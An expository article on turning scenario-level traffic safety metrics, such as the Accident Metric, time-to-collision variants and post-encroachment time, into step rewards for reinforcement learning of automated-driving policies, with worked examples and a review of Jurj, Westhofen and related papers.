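# Using scenario-level safety metrics to train driving policies by reinforcement learning

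## Driving scenarios, safety metrics and step rewards

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that highly rated actions become more likely. Researchers use the method to train the software that accelerates, brakes and steers automated vehicles, usually in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. They must choose how to calculate the rating, and could use many of the metrics that traffic researchers have devised since the 1970s to measure how dangerous a piece of driving is.

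Some of these metrics are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. For example, a designer might want a simulated car to follow another along a straight road without an accident. The Accident Metric (AM) measures this directly, with a value of 1 if an accident happened during the drive and 0 if none did. If the drive lasts a minute and the simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, the learning algorithm needs 600 rewards, one after each decision to speed up, hold speed or brake. AM gives only one number for the whole drive, and it is normally available only at the end.

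### Scenes, scenarios and criticality metrics

Engineers who test automated vehicles distinguish a scene from a scenario. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (Zipfl, Zöllner and colleagues, 2022) follows the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 and defines a scene as all the road users and their observable states at one moment, together with surroundings such as the lanes and the weather. A scenario is a chronological sequence of scenes and the transitions between them. In the car-following case, a scene consists of two positions, two speeds and the road, and the scenario is the whole minute of driving. In training, one scenario is one episode, which is the driving between one simulator reset and the next.

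A criticality metric measures some aspect of danger in traffic. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review and catalogue of such metrics, defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. It defines a scene-level metric as a function that takes a scene and a time and returns a value on some scale that includes infinity. A scenario-level metric takes a whole time series instead. Taking the maximum, minimum, mean or sum of a scene-level metric over the steps produces a scenario-level metric, but the step values generally cannot be recovered from the result.

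Some scene-level metrics, such as headway (the distance to the car in front), can be computed from the scene alone. Most of the others also need an assumption about what the road users will do next, called the prediction model. Different prediction models can give very different values for the same scene. Time to collision (TTC), for example, is the predicted time until two road users collide. Suppose the following car drives at 15 metres per second, the leader at 10, and the gap is 20 metres. If both hold their speed, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and TTC is 4 seconds. If the prediction model instead assumes that the leader brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the leader stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres. By then the follower has covered 30 metres and reached it, so TTC is 2 seconds. If the follower were slower than the leader, the constant-speed model would predict no collision,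 and TTC would be infinite.

Whatever one thinks of the prediction, TTC has a value at every step. An engineer can compute it in situ, which means during the scenario, at the current step, without knowing how the rest will go. AM is a different kind of quantity. Westhofen (2026), in *Criticality Metrics*, the online supplement to the catalogue, defines it for a scenario Sc as

AM(Sc) = 0 if no accident happened during Sc, and 1 otherwise.

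The entry lists no run-time capability and no prediction model for AM, since the metric is computed after the scenario ends. Accident databases such as the German GIDAS use AM implicitly by recording the scenarios in which it equals 1. The entry rates AM's specificity as maximal, because every accident is critical, and its sensitivity as low, because AM is 0 for every dangerous drive that ended without contact. Its reliability is also low, because a car that stops ten centimetres short scores 0 and a car that touches scores 1, though the two drives were almost equally dangerous. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but for a metric this simple they follow almost directly from the definition.

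### What the learning algorithm does with a reward

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. The state is the information on which the learner acts. For the following car, the gap, the difference in speed, and the car's own speed might be enough. An action is what the learner can choose at a step, here an amount of acceleration or braking. The policy is the rule being trained, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after an action, so it covers both the physics of the car and the behaviour of everyone else on the road.

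After each action the algorithm receives the step reward. Penalties are simply negative rewards. The algorithm does not try to make each step reward as large as possible on its own, since flooring the accelerator may pay well for two seconds and badly in the third. It looks at the return, the sum of the step rewards over the episode with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards at steps 1 to n, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash penalty of 100 lowers the return by about 90 if the crash is one second ahead, and by about 5 if it is thirty seconds ahead. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode might go.

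Many algorithms also learn a value function, which gives the return the policy can expect from each state onward. The value of a state equals the expected sum of the step reward and γ times the value of the next state. This relation lets the algorithm judge an action without waiting for the episode to end. Suppose a state with a 50-metre gap and equal speeds has a value of −1, and a state with an 8-metre gap that is closing fast has a value of −60. If an action moves the car from the first state towards the second, the drop in value shows that the action was a poor choice, even before any collision.

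All this requires the step reward to depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. (Some formulations leave out the next state.) The value function assigns one number to each state, and that number must be right however the car got there. For example, a simulator might let a drive continue after a light bump. Ten seconds later the car is 30 metres behind the leader at equal speed, and another car that never touched anything is in exactly the same position. The three numbers that make up the state are identical for both cars, but AM is already certain to be 1 for the drive with the bump and is still undecided for the other. A reward that depends on AM would therefore need information that the state does not include. The designer could add a record of the bump to the state, but would first have to notice that it is missing.

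### Where the problem comes from

In *Towards Safe and Sustainable Autonomous Vehicles Using Environmentally-Friendly Criticality Metrics* (2022, correction published May 2023), Jurj and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center in Oldenburg argued that if engineers will judge the finished car by criticality metrics, it makes sense to include those metrics in the training reward. The idea had a precedent at the same institute, where Westhofen and several of his co-authors worked. Westhofen and colleagues had listed "objective function" among the uses of criticality metrics. On their account, a driving function can be framed as an optimisation problem with demands of efficacy, comfort and safety, and minimising a criticality metric is one way to address safety.

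Jurj and colleagues took most of their metrics from that catalogue and added a few from elsewhere. Their numbered list has 46, and three more on emissions and energy use follow separately. For each safety metric, they asked whether a reinforcement-learning algorithm could use it, and then what behaviour the car would learn from it. The second question rules out some metrics that sound sensible. For instance, a car penalised for encroachment time, which is the time it spends inside a conflict area such as a crossing, may learn to rush through, even though spending less time there seems safer. Jurj and colleagues therefore required that the behaviour the designer wants also be the behaviour that scores best on the metric. They then trained six cars, each on a different reward.

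AM passes that test easily, since a policy that never crashes has the best possible score. However, Jurj and colleagues call it "not directly applicable" as a reward term because it is a scenario-level metric and cannot be computed in situ. They agree that the aim should be to have no accidents, but recommend using their own scene-level counterpart, the Collision Indicator.

This verdict rules out less than it first seems to. AM cannot supply a reward at each step, but it can still score a whole drive during training. Westhofen and colleagues wrote that whether an objective function must be computable at run time depends on whether it is used in training or in live decision-making. A car on the road has to act before the scenario is over, when AM is not yet available. A simulator can play the scenario to its end, compute AM, and only then update the policy. Jurj and colleagues describe training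 similarly. They run the current policy for some time steps up to a finite horizon, and the reward function then evaluates the resulting trajectories. By that description, the score for the whole drive is available by the time the algorithm learns from it.

Their assessments of other metrics also show that being scenario-level does not count equally against every metric. They describe Time Exposed TTC, the total time for which TTC stays below a chosen threshold, as "not directly applicable" too, but later note that a designer can adapt it to episodes of finite length by replacing the integral with a sum. They accept the Crash Potential Index in principle, provided that it can be evaluated. This index, also scenario-level, is the average over the scenario of the probability that braking could not prevent a collision. Whether a metric is usable therefore depends at least as much on how it builds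 up over the drive as on whether it is scenario-level.

Westhofen and colleagues raise a separate objection to AM. In a worked example, they narrow down 43 metrics to find ones that could guide a search for dangerous left turns at an intersection. They exclude AM because its two values are only categories, whereas an optimisation algorithm needs values it can rank. This objection matters little for reinforcement learning, because 0 is clearly better than 1 and the learner works with an average over many drives. The average of AM is the share of drives with an accident, which can take values between 0 and 1 and falls as the policy improves. AM is therefore a sensible training goal, even though it is a coarse measure of any single drive.

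### Three difficulties under one name

A scenario-level metric may not work as a step reward for any of three reasons: its value is not available yet, it is not a sum over steps, or it gives little information about which action was at fault. A metric can have one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

Jurj and colleagues name timing as the cause. Twenty seconds into a one-minute scenario with no accident so far, AM has no final value, because an accident may still happen in the remaining forty seconds. A running score of 0 means only that no accident has happened yet. An algorithm that needs the metric's final value at every step therefore cannot get it, however much computing power is available. In simulation, though, the designer can often wait until the scenario ends and use the final value then.

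A return is a sum of step rewards, and some scenario-level metrics are sums too. Time Exposed TTC grows by a tenth of a second at each step where TTC is below the threshold and doesn't change at other steps, so it can be written as a return. The smallest gap during a drive can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards for each gap. For example, a drive with gaps of 30, 8 and 25 metres scores 8, but if the reward at each step is the gap itself, the return is 63. No other fixed reward per gap works either, because a one-step drive at 8 metres requires a reward of 8 for that gap, and two steps at 8 metres then add up to 16 when the smallest gap is still 8. AM has a milder version of this problem, since it stays at 1 after two separate bumps in one drive, while a reward of 1 per bump adds up to 2.

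Suppose the designer waits until the end of the minute and gives the algorithm a single penalty if AM is 1. AM is known by then, and the total reward is still a sum over steps, even if only the last term is non-zero. But the car made 600 decisions, and the penalty does not show which of them caused the crash. Perhaps the car accelerated into a closing gap at step 540, then braked as hard as it could from step 570 until it hit the leader at step 600. The acceleration was a mistake and the braking was right, but the same penalty follows both. Working out which actions caused an outcome is the problem of credit assignment. Good scores also fail to separate good driving from bad. A car that stopped half a metre short of the leader and one that stayed 50 metres clear throughout both receive 0. The algorithm can learn that the second car drove better only from other drives, in which the first car's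 habits led to a crash.

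## Finding out when a metric's value is known

A designer can work out from a metric's formula, before any training, when the metric will have a value. The common ways of grouping metrics give little help with this. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier scheme that groups criticality metrics by what they measure, such as the gaps between road users, the difficulty of avoiding a crash, or the energy of the impact. The group for gaps includes TTC, the time spent below a TTC threshold, and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A simulator can compute TTC at any step, but the time below a threshold can keep growing until the drive ends, and post-encroachment time has no value until the second road user arrives.

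In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish evaluating a finished data set from run-time verification, which checks safety during the drive to help plan and control the car. They note that some metrics serve both purposes. Training in simulation falls between the two, because the drive is finished but the algorithm still needs a reward for each step.

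### The procedure

The designer first writes out the metric's formula and notes when the simulator can supply each quantity in it. Positions and speeds in the current scene are available immediately, as are predictions, since the prediction model works from the current scene. The simulator can store positions and speeds from earlier scenes. A quantity from a later scene, such as the time a pedestrian actually steps onto a crossing, is available only when the simulator reaches that scene. In general, the metric's final value can be calculated once the last of these quantities is available.

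A metric's value is sometimes certain before the drive ends, so the designer looks for the step at which nothing in the rest of the drive could change it. Before that step, there is often a limit on the final value. For example, a total that can only grow will end up at least as high as it is now. The designer also has to check whether the metric always gets a value. Some metrics depend on an event that may never happen, and the training code then needs a rule for drives without that event.

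AM is known to be 1 as soon as a crash happens, but it is known to be 0 only when the scenario ends, and the simulator's stopping rule determines when that is. Jurj and colleagues stopped each run at a collision or after a set number of steps, so a value of 0 was known only at the step limit.

### Sums and extremes

Time Exposed TTC (TET) and Time Integrated TTC (TIT) add up danger over the drive. For steps of length Δt and a threshold τ, they are

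TET = Σ Δt, over all steps where TTC ≤ τ

TIT = Σ (τ − TTC) · Δt, over the same steps.

Unlike TET, TIT takes into account how far TTC fell below the threshold. With a threshold of 2 s, spending 0.1 s at a TTC of 1.5 s adds 0.1 s to TET and 0.05 s² to TIT. Westhofen and colleagues write both metrics as integrals over continuous time, but the original definition of TET used discrete time steps, as a simulator does.

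Each step's contribution to TET and TIT is known once the simulator has computed TTC for that step. The totals are final only when the scenario ends, but the amount they can still rise is limited. With ten seconds left and a threshold of 2 seconds, TET can rise by at most 10 s and TIT by at most 20 s². Every drive gets a value, since a step with infinite TTC adds nothing.

The lowest TTC of a drive can only fall as the drive continues, so the lowest value so far is an upper limit on the final one. However, a single step's contribution is not final. A TTC of 3 seconds may be the lowest until a later step has a TTC of 1 second, after which the earlier step has no effect on the result. The minimum is settled early only if it reaches zero, which means contact.

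Westhofen and colleagues also list quantiles among the ways to summarise a scene-level metric over time, but quantiles are harder to bound in advance because later steps can raise or lower them. Westhofen and colleagues see no basis yet for calling any one summary the best and ask for experiments that compare them.

Distance of closest encounter (DCE) needs more care, because the name covers two quantities. Jurj and colleagues describe DCE as the smallest distance between two road users during a whole scenario, and that distance is settled only at the end or at contact. In Westhofen's online entry, DCE belongs to a particular time t:

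DCE(t) = the smallest distance between the two predicted positions at any time from t onward.

This version has a value at every step. Jurj and colleagues print a formula of the same form, so whether its value is known at every step depends on whether the later positions are predicted or actual. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10. The constant-speed model predicts contact, so DCE is 0. If the follower brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared until it matches the leader's speed, the gap shrinks by only 5 metres, and the smallest actual distance is 15 metres.

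TTC can have the same ambiguity. Instead of using a prediction model, a designer could look up when the cars collided in a finished simulated drive. Jurj and colleagues warn that a drive without a collision then has no such time, and that filling in a number would not fully match the definition. TTC would also lose its main advantage, since it would depend on later scenes.

### Gaps between events

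Encroachment time (ET) and post-encroachment time (PET) both depend on when road users enter and leave a conflict area:

ET = t(exit) − t(entry)

PET = t(entry of the second) − t(exit of the first).

Suppose a car enters an intersection 12 seconds into the scenario and leaves it at 14.5 seconds, and a cyclist enters at 16 seconds. The car's ET is 2.5 seconds, which is known when the car leaves. PET is 1.5 seconds, which is known when the cyclist enters. If the scenario lasts a minute, both are known long before the end. But neither has a value at 11 seconds, when the car must decide whether to go first.

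PET has a lower bound even before the cyclist enters. At 15.5 seconds the cyclist has still not entered, so PET will be at least 1 second. One threshold for a critical encounter in Westhofen's entry is a PET under 1 second, which this encounter can no longer meet. A designer who only needs to know which side of a threshold a metric falls on may therefore not have to wait for its exact value.

PET may also never get a value, because the cyclist may turn off before reaching the intersection, or the car may stop inside it and have no exit time. Westhofen's entry treats PET as undefined if both road users are inside before either has left, although this could be the most dangerous case. Jurj and colleagues subtract the car's exit time from the cyclist's entry time even then, and say that a driver should especially avoid values below zero. With their method, if the cyclist enters at 13.5 seconds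 and the car leaves at 14.5, PET is −1 second, and its value is known when the car leaves. Under Westhofen's convention, training code that skips every drive with an undefined PET ignores the drives in which both were in the intersection together.

Time to accident is the TTC at the moment a road user first takes evasive action, so its value is known as soon as the simulator detects that action. If a car hits the vehicle ahead without braking or swerving, time to accident is undefined. Singh and colleagues date the metric to 1967, making it one of the first vehicle safety metrics.

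A metric computed from another metric has no value until the other one does. The Conflict Index, for example, combines PET with the energy that a hypothetical crash would release, so it cannot be computed before PET is known, whatever the energy estimate is based on.

### Averages

The Crash Potential Index (CPI) averages a probability over the drive:

CPI = (1/T) · Σ P(required braking exceeds available braking) · Δt

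Here T is the length of the scenario. At each step, a prediction model gives the braking the car would need to avoid a collision. The car's available braking is uncertain because it depends on things like the road surface and the brakes, and the definition assumes it is normally distributed. The simulator can therefore compute each step's probability immediately if it has this distribution.

Suppose a six-second drive, sampled once a second, has probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 0.6, so CPI, their average, is 0.1. If the car then drives for six more seconds without danger, CPI falls to 0.05, although the dangerous part of the drive hasn't changed. So the running average, unlike TET, can go down.

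This difficulty disappears if all scenarios have the same length. The designer then knows T from the start and can divide each step's probability by it immediately, so the total can only grow. If a crash ends some scenarios early, T and the weight of each step are unknown until the scenario ends. The same applies to TET and TIT if the designer divides them by the duration, as Westhofen and colleagues and Jurj and colleagues both suggest for comparing scenarios of different lengths.

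### Two drives compared

A small example shows how the kinds of metric differ. Two drives last six seconds each, and the simulator samples TTC once a second. In drive A, TTC is 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 2 and 5 seconds, so the car comes close to a crash and recovers. In drive B, TTC is 6, 6, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8 seconds. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the metrics have the following values.

| Metric | A after three samples | A at the end | B after three samples | B at the end |
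|---|---|---|---|---|
| TET | 1 s | 3 s | 1 s | 4 s |
| TIT | 0.5 s² | 1.5 s² | 0.2 s² | 0.8 s² |
| Lowest TTC | 1.5 s | 1 s | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| AM | 0 so far | 0 | 0 so far | 0 |

TET ranks drive B as more dangerous, because it spent longer below the threshold. TIT and the lowest TTC both rank drive A as more dangerous, because it came closer to a collision. AM ranks them equally. The fifth sample of drive A, where TTC is exactly 2 seconds, counts towards TET but adds nothing to TIT.

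After three samples, the final TET must lie between 1 and 4 seconds in both drives. TIT will be at least 0.5 s² in A and 0.2 s² in B, and the lowest TTC will be at most 1.5 seconds in A and 1.8 seconds in B. AM could still be 1 for either. These limits do not settle any of the rankings. The drives remain tied on TET through the fifth sample, and B moves ahead only at the sixth, so an algorithm that compared them on TET any earlier would have found no difference.

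The rankings also depend on the threshold. Westhofen's entry for TTC lists several that researchers have used, including 1.5 and 3 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, TET is 2 s for drive A and 0 for drive B, so TET now also ranks A as worse. At 3 seconds, TET is 4 s for both, and TIT is 4.5 s² for A and 4.8 s² for B, so TIT now ranks B as worse. The simulator can compute every number in this example on time, but the designer has to set the threshold before the numbers can be interpreted.

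Such disagreements are common in real traffic data. Singh and colleagues applied 51 variants of their 33 metrics to recordings of cars following other vehicles, some from normal highway driving and some from collisions and near misses. They sorted each metric's output into categories and calculated how far each pair of metrics agreed, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262. Some of that spread is expected because the set includes metrics as different as jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and the collision rate. Still, a designer who switches to a metric that is available sooner cannot assume that it will rank drives the same way as the one it replaces.

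### Run-time capability and the published verdicts

The catalogue's own property for availability is called run-time capability. Westhofen and colleagues define it as whether an application can compute the metric from incoming data while it runs. Their example is a test vehicle that filters its recordings live. If the vehicle has no buffer, it must finish computing the metric before the next sample arrives. The property therefore also covers computing speed, which matters less in simulation because the simulated traffic can be paused during the computation.

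Westhofen's entries give "yes" for TTC and DCE, and "no" for AM, ET, PET and CPI. TET and TIT are marked "Yes, but only retrospectively", which makes sense because they are running totals, so a computer can calculate them at any moment for the part of the drive that is over. The "no" for CPI is harder to understand. Like TIT, CPI adds up a quantity that is available at each step, and it then divides the sum by the duration. The entry for TET suggests the same division, but TET is still marked "yes". A designer should therefore treat the property as a first hint and check the formula.

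Several of Jurj and colleagues' verdicts on reward terms conflict. They treat TIT and TET the same way, rejecting each as a direct reward term but later allowing it with a sum in place of the integral. A simulator that advances in steps already computes the integral as a sum, so this change makes very little difference. The two statements are compatible only if the rejection is about having the final value at every step and the later approval is about scoring a finished drive.

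Their verdicts on PET and the Conflict Index have a similar problem. They reject PET as a direct reward term because it has no prediction model and so is not available in situ. They accept the Conflict Index in principle, provided the designer can evaluate it, although its formula contains PET. They also accept off-road loss, which averages a car's distance from the drivable area over a whole trajectory. That makes it the same kind of metric as CPI, yet they say it can be computed at run time if the nearest drivable point is known.

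They later suggest using PET with caution where only one vehicle should be in the conflict area at a time. The designer would penalise drives in which the trained car enters while another vehicle is still there. This rule is sensible, and the simulator can check it from the vehicles' current positions. However, the rule doesn't use the value of PET, so it doesn't show that PET is available in time.

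The clearest error is how Jurj and colleagues classify the dangerous-situation flag from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe driving. The flag is 1 if another road user is closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways, and 0 otherwise. They call it a scenario-level metric and therefore hardly applicable in situ. But the formula they print compares current distances with safe distances, so a simulator can compute the flag at every step, and Westhofen lists it as having full run-time capability.

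Jurj and colleagues also object to the flag for reasons unrelated to timing. They point out that it doesn't show how far a car has violated the safe distance or for how long. The first point is fair, but the duration can easily be found by counting the steps at which the flag is 1. They also write that the flag is unsuitable for training a single car because it depends on how other vehicles move. Headway and TTC depend on this just as much, and they trained single cars on both.

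"Cannot be computed in situ" can therefore mean that an event has not happened yet, that later steps can still change the value, or that the length of the drive is unknown. The description is wrong for the RSS flag, which can be computed in situ. The table gives the obstacle for each metric and when its value is settled.

| Metric | Obstacle | When it is settled |
|---|---|---|
| AM | An accident may still happen | At the first accident, otherwise at the end |
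| TET, TIT | Later steps may add to the total | At the end, but each step's addition is final at once |
| Lowest TTC, smallest actual distance | A later step may go lower | At contact, otherwise at the end |
| Predicted DCE | None, given a prediction model | At each step, for that step |
| ET | The road user is still in the conflict area | When it leaves, if it does |
| PET | The second road user has not entered yet | When it enters, if it does; undefined or negative if both are inside at once |
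| CPI | Later steps count, and the length may be unknown | At the end; each step's share is final at once if the length is fixed |
| RSS flag | None | At each step, for that step |

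## Turning a scenario metric into an exact step reward

AM's final value is unknown for most of a drive, but a designer can still convert it exactly into step rewards. The simulator gives a reward of −1 at the first collision and 0 at every other step. With a discount factor of 1, the return is −1 for a drive with an accident and 0 for a drive without one, which equals −AM.

The expected return is then minus the probability of an accident. A policy that crashes in 3 of every 100 drives has an expected return of −0.03, and the policy with the highest expected return crashes least often. Similarly, if the value function is −0.2 at a state, the current policy goes on to crash in a fifth of the drives that reach that state.

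The reward must penalize only the first collision, because AM is 1 whether the car collides once or twice. The simplest way to do this is to end the episode at the collision. If the drive has to continue, the designer adds a record of the collision to the state, and the simulator applies the penalty only when that record changes. If every drive has a fixed length, the state should also include the time left, because a car tailgating with fifty seconds to go is more likely to crash than one tailgating in the last second, even though the two scenes look the same.

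### The Collision Indicator

Jurj and colleagues published a version of this reward as the Collision Indicator (CollI), which they designed for reinforcement learning. For one car following another, they define it as

CollI = 0 if p₁ < p₂, and 1 otherwise,

where p₁ is the follower's position along the road and p₂ is the leader's. On a single lane the follower cannot draw level with the leader without hitting it, so the two positions are enough to infer a collision. The simulator can check them at every step and needs no prediction model.

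CollI and AM would have given the same reward in the experiment by Jurj and colleagues, although they say that designers should clearly prefer CollI because AM considers whole scenarios and is therefore "much less informative". Each of the six cars received a penalty of 3,000 when it reached the leader's position, and the collision also ended the run. A penalty of 3,000 times AM, applied at the end of the run, would have come at the same step.

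The preference matters only if the drive continues after a crash. If the follower hits the leader at step 200 of 600, a penalty based on CollI arrives at once. A penalty based on AM and given at the end arrives 400 steps later, after many actions that had nothing to do with the crash. But CollI stays at 1 while the follower is level with the leader or ahead of it. If that lasts three seconds, or 30 steps, CollI adds up to 30, while AM is still 1. To recover AM, the designer has to penalize only the first step at which CollI is 1.

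The definition fits little besides car following, because a car that overtakes in the next lane also passes the leader's position, and a car that hits a pedestrian or a barrier may never pass a leader. Even in car following, if p₁ and p₂ are the centres of two cars 4.5 metres long, CollI changes to 1 only after the follower has moved 4.5 metres into the leader. Outside car following, a designer would use the simulator's own test for contact between vehicle bodies.

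*AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024), a set of driving benchmarks for training on recorded data, uses an accident term of this more general kind. The term is −1 if the car's own action contributed to an accident and 0 otherwise, and changing into a lane that does not exist counts as an accident. AM counts every accident in the scenario, so a car that another driver hits from behind through no fault of its own would score differently on the two. The accident term is one of five in the reward, alongside terms for speed, useful lane changes and safe distances, and it typically has the largest weight.

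### Paying the change in a running value

The first-collision reward is a special case of a more general method. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, start from a problem in which each step produces a number x, and the goal depends on all these numbers in some way other than their sum. The goal might be their maximum, their minimum or their mean. If f is the function that turns the numbers into a score, the reward at step t is

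rₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ) − f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The first reward is f(x₁). Each later reward is how much the latest number changes the score. When the rewards are added up, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total equals the final score.

The simulator must calculate this change from the current step, so the designer adds a memory to the state. For a maximum, the memory is the highest value so far, and the reward is the amount by which the new value exceeds it, or 0 if it does not. AM is the maximum of the collision checks over a drive, so its memory is a single yes or no for whether a collision has happened, and its only non-zero reward comes at the first collision.

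Nägele and colleagues prove that, under any policy, the expected return of the rewritten problem equals the expected score of the original one. The equality therefore holds even early in training, when the policy is still poor. With a discount factor of 1, a designer can read the accident rate or the average closest distance directly from the training curve. The method changes only the simulator's states and rewards, so the learning algorithm stays the same.

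The policy must receive the memory as an input; keeping it only in the reward code is not enough. Nägele and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-step problem in which the score is the smaller of two numbers. The first number is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the learner chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, the gamble is better, with an average score of 0.7 against 0. After a −1, the certain 0 is better because the score cannot rise above −1 and the gamble might lower it to −2. A learner that receives the first number averages −0.15, while an earlier method without the memory always takes the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

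The same applies to the smallest distance on the road. Two cars may each close from 25 metres to 10, but if one of them has already been within 5 metres, only the other car's smallest distance changes.

Storing the whole history in the state works for any score, but it adds hundreds of numbers by the end of a minute's drive. Nägele and colleagues describe a large class of scores that need only a few. In this class, the score depends on the number of steps and a fixed set of running quantities, each updated from its previous value and the newest number by an operation such as adding or taking the minimum. Most scenario-level metrics built from a scene-level one belong to this class. Quantiles are an exception. To find the 5th percentile of TTC over 600 steps, the simulator has to store about the thirty lowest values so far.

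The table gives the memory and the reward for some of the metrics. "Shortfall" in the last row means the amount by which PET falls below a threshold.

| Metric | Memory added to the state | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| AM | Whether a collision has happened; none if a collision ends the episode | −1 at the first collision, otherwise 0 |
| TET | None | −Δt if TTC is at or below the threshold, otherwise 0 |
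| Smallest distance | The smallest distance so far | The change in the smallest distance; at the first step, the distance itself |
| CPI | The sum of the probabilities and the number of steps | Minus the change in the average so far |
| PET shortfall | Who is in the conflict area, and a clock | Minus the shortfall, when the second road user enters |

For CPI, some of the changes are refunds. The earlier six-second drive had probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 that braking could not prevent a collision. The average so far rises to 0.033 at the third step and 0.125 at the fourth, then falls to 0.12 and finally to 0.1. The car pays 0.033 and 0.092, and gets back 0.005 and 0.02. If the scenario ends when the car reaches a destination, the car can collect more refunds by dawdling on an empty stretch of road. The reward is exact, and the loophole comes from the metric itself. (The formula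 for a mean that Nägele and colleagues print divides by one step too many, so its total comes out slightly low.)

One of their experiments tests whether an exact reward for an extreme is worth the extra effort. They trained simulated spacecraft to land in random wind and penalised the highest speed reached during the descent. For comparison, they trained others with a penalty on the square of the speed at every step. They varied the weight of the penalty and trained five policies for each setting. The exact reward consistently gave a better trade-off between landing well and keeping the top speed low. This is encouraging, but landing a spacecraft is much simpler than driving in traffic, and they tried only one form of step penalty.

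### Closest distance and post-encroachment time

The drive in the earlier example had gaps of 30, 8 and 25 metres. Its smallest gap was 8, which no fixed reward per gap could reproduce. With the memory, the rewards are 30, −22 and 0, which add up to 8. A drive that stays at 8 metres for two steps receives 8 and then 0, so it also scores 8.

An exact reward also reproduces the faults of its metric. Jurj and colleagues object that the closest distance leaves out everything else in the scenario. Two cars driving very fast with a fairly large gap would score better than two cars moving slowly in a traffic jam, although the fast pair may have much less time to react. The designer could instead use the same memory to store the smallest time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed.

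PET takes more thought, because it has no value until two events have happened. Jurj and colleagues say that a scene-level variant would have to be defined before PET could be used in training. The simulator can provide one by starting a clock when the first road user leaves the conflict area. The time on the clock when the second road user enters is the PET.

A penalty on short gaps works better as a reward than a bonus equal to PET. The bonus would reward the second road user for waiting as long as possible, and Jurj and colleagues also expect it to teach low speeds. It would also have no sensible value for a drive in which the second road user never comes. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the penalty is 2 minus PET if PET is below 2, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the car left the intersection at 14.5 seconds and the cyclist entered at 16, so PET is 1.5 seconds and the simulator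 applies a penalty of 0.5 when the cyclist enters. If the cyclist turns off before the intersection, there is no penalty. Once the clock passes 2 seconds, the penalty can only be 0, so the simulator can stop the clock.

If the cyclist enters at 13.5 seconds, while the car is still inside, PET is −1 second by the convention of Jurj and colleagues, and the penalty should be 3. The simulator can apply a penalty of 2 when the cyclist enters, since PET can no longer be above zero, and then add 0.1 for each of the ten steps that both remain inside. The total is 3, and most of it is applied a second earlier than if the simulator waited for the car to leave.

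This rule has two gaps. A trained car that never enters the intersection receives no penalty, so the reward also needs a term for making progress. If the scenario ends half a second after the first road user leaves, a dangerous crossing may go unpenalized because the second road user had no time to enter. The designer can prevent that by running the simulation for two more seconds.

A memory that tracks events in this way is a small automaton, called a reward machine or reward automaton. It moves from "nobody inside" to "first road user inside" to "clock running", and each move has its own reward. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, builds reward automata for driving with UPPAAL, a program that checks formal models of timed systems. Gu reports that they greatly improve learning, especially when the car has several objectives. Writing the reward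 as an automaton also makes its cases explicit, which makes a missing case easier to spot, such as both road users being inside at once.

### An equation for the smallest margin

For extremes, designers can also leave the reward alone and change the equation from which the algorithm learns values. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still stay clear of failure. It uses a safety margin l(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. For a following car, l(s) could be the gap minus 2 metres. The value V(s) is the smallest margin from now on, if the car acts as well as possible. A recent paper on safety filters for robots, *CrossSafe* (2026), gives the standard equation in this form:

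V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest one still to come. The equation is correct, but an algorithm cannot rely on it because it also has wrong solutions. If no margin is ever below −100, a value of −100 for every state satisfies the equation, whatever the cars are doing. This can happen because the update is not a contraction. Ordinary value learning uses a contraction, which brings any two sets of estimates closer together with each update, so only one solution is possible.

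Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made such problems learnable with a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

The first term gives the present margin a small weight of 1 − γ, which is 0.01 if γ is 0.99. The second term is the original equation with a weight of γ. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. The drive stops at the present step with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margin counts. Otherwise it continues, and a later margin may be lower. The update is now a contraction with a unique solution, which approaches the true smallest margin as γ approaches 1. Anyone who copies the equation should check the sign convention first. *λ-Reachability*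 (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, uses a maximum where the other papers use a minimum, because larger numbers there mean more danger.

Fisac and colleagues compared values learned this way with analytic and numerical solutions, then trained on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Exact methods had been practical only for small problems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted equation from the same family for last-moment driving manoeuvres.

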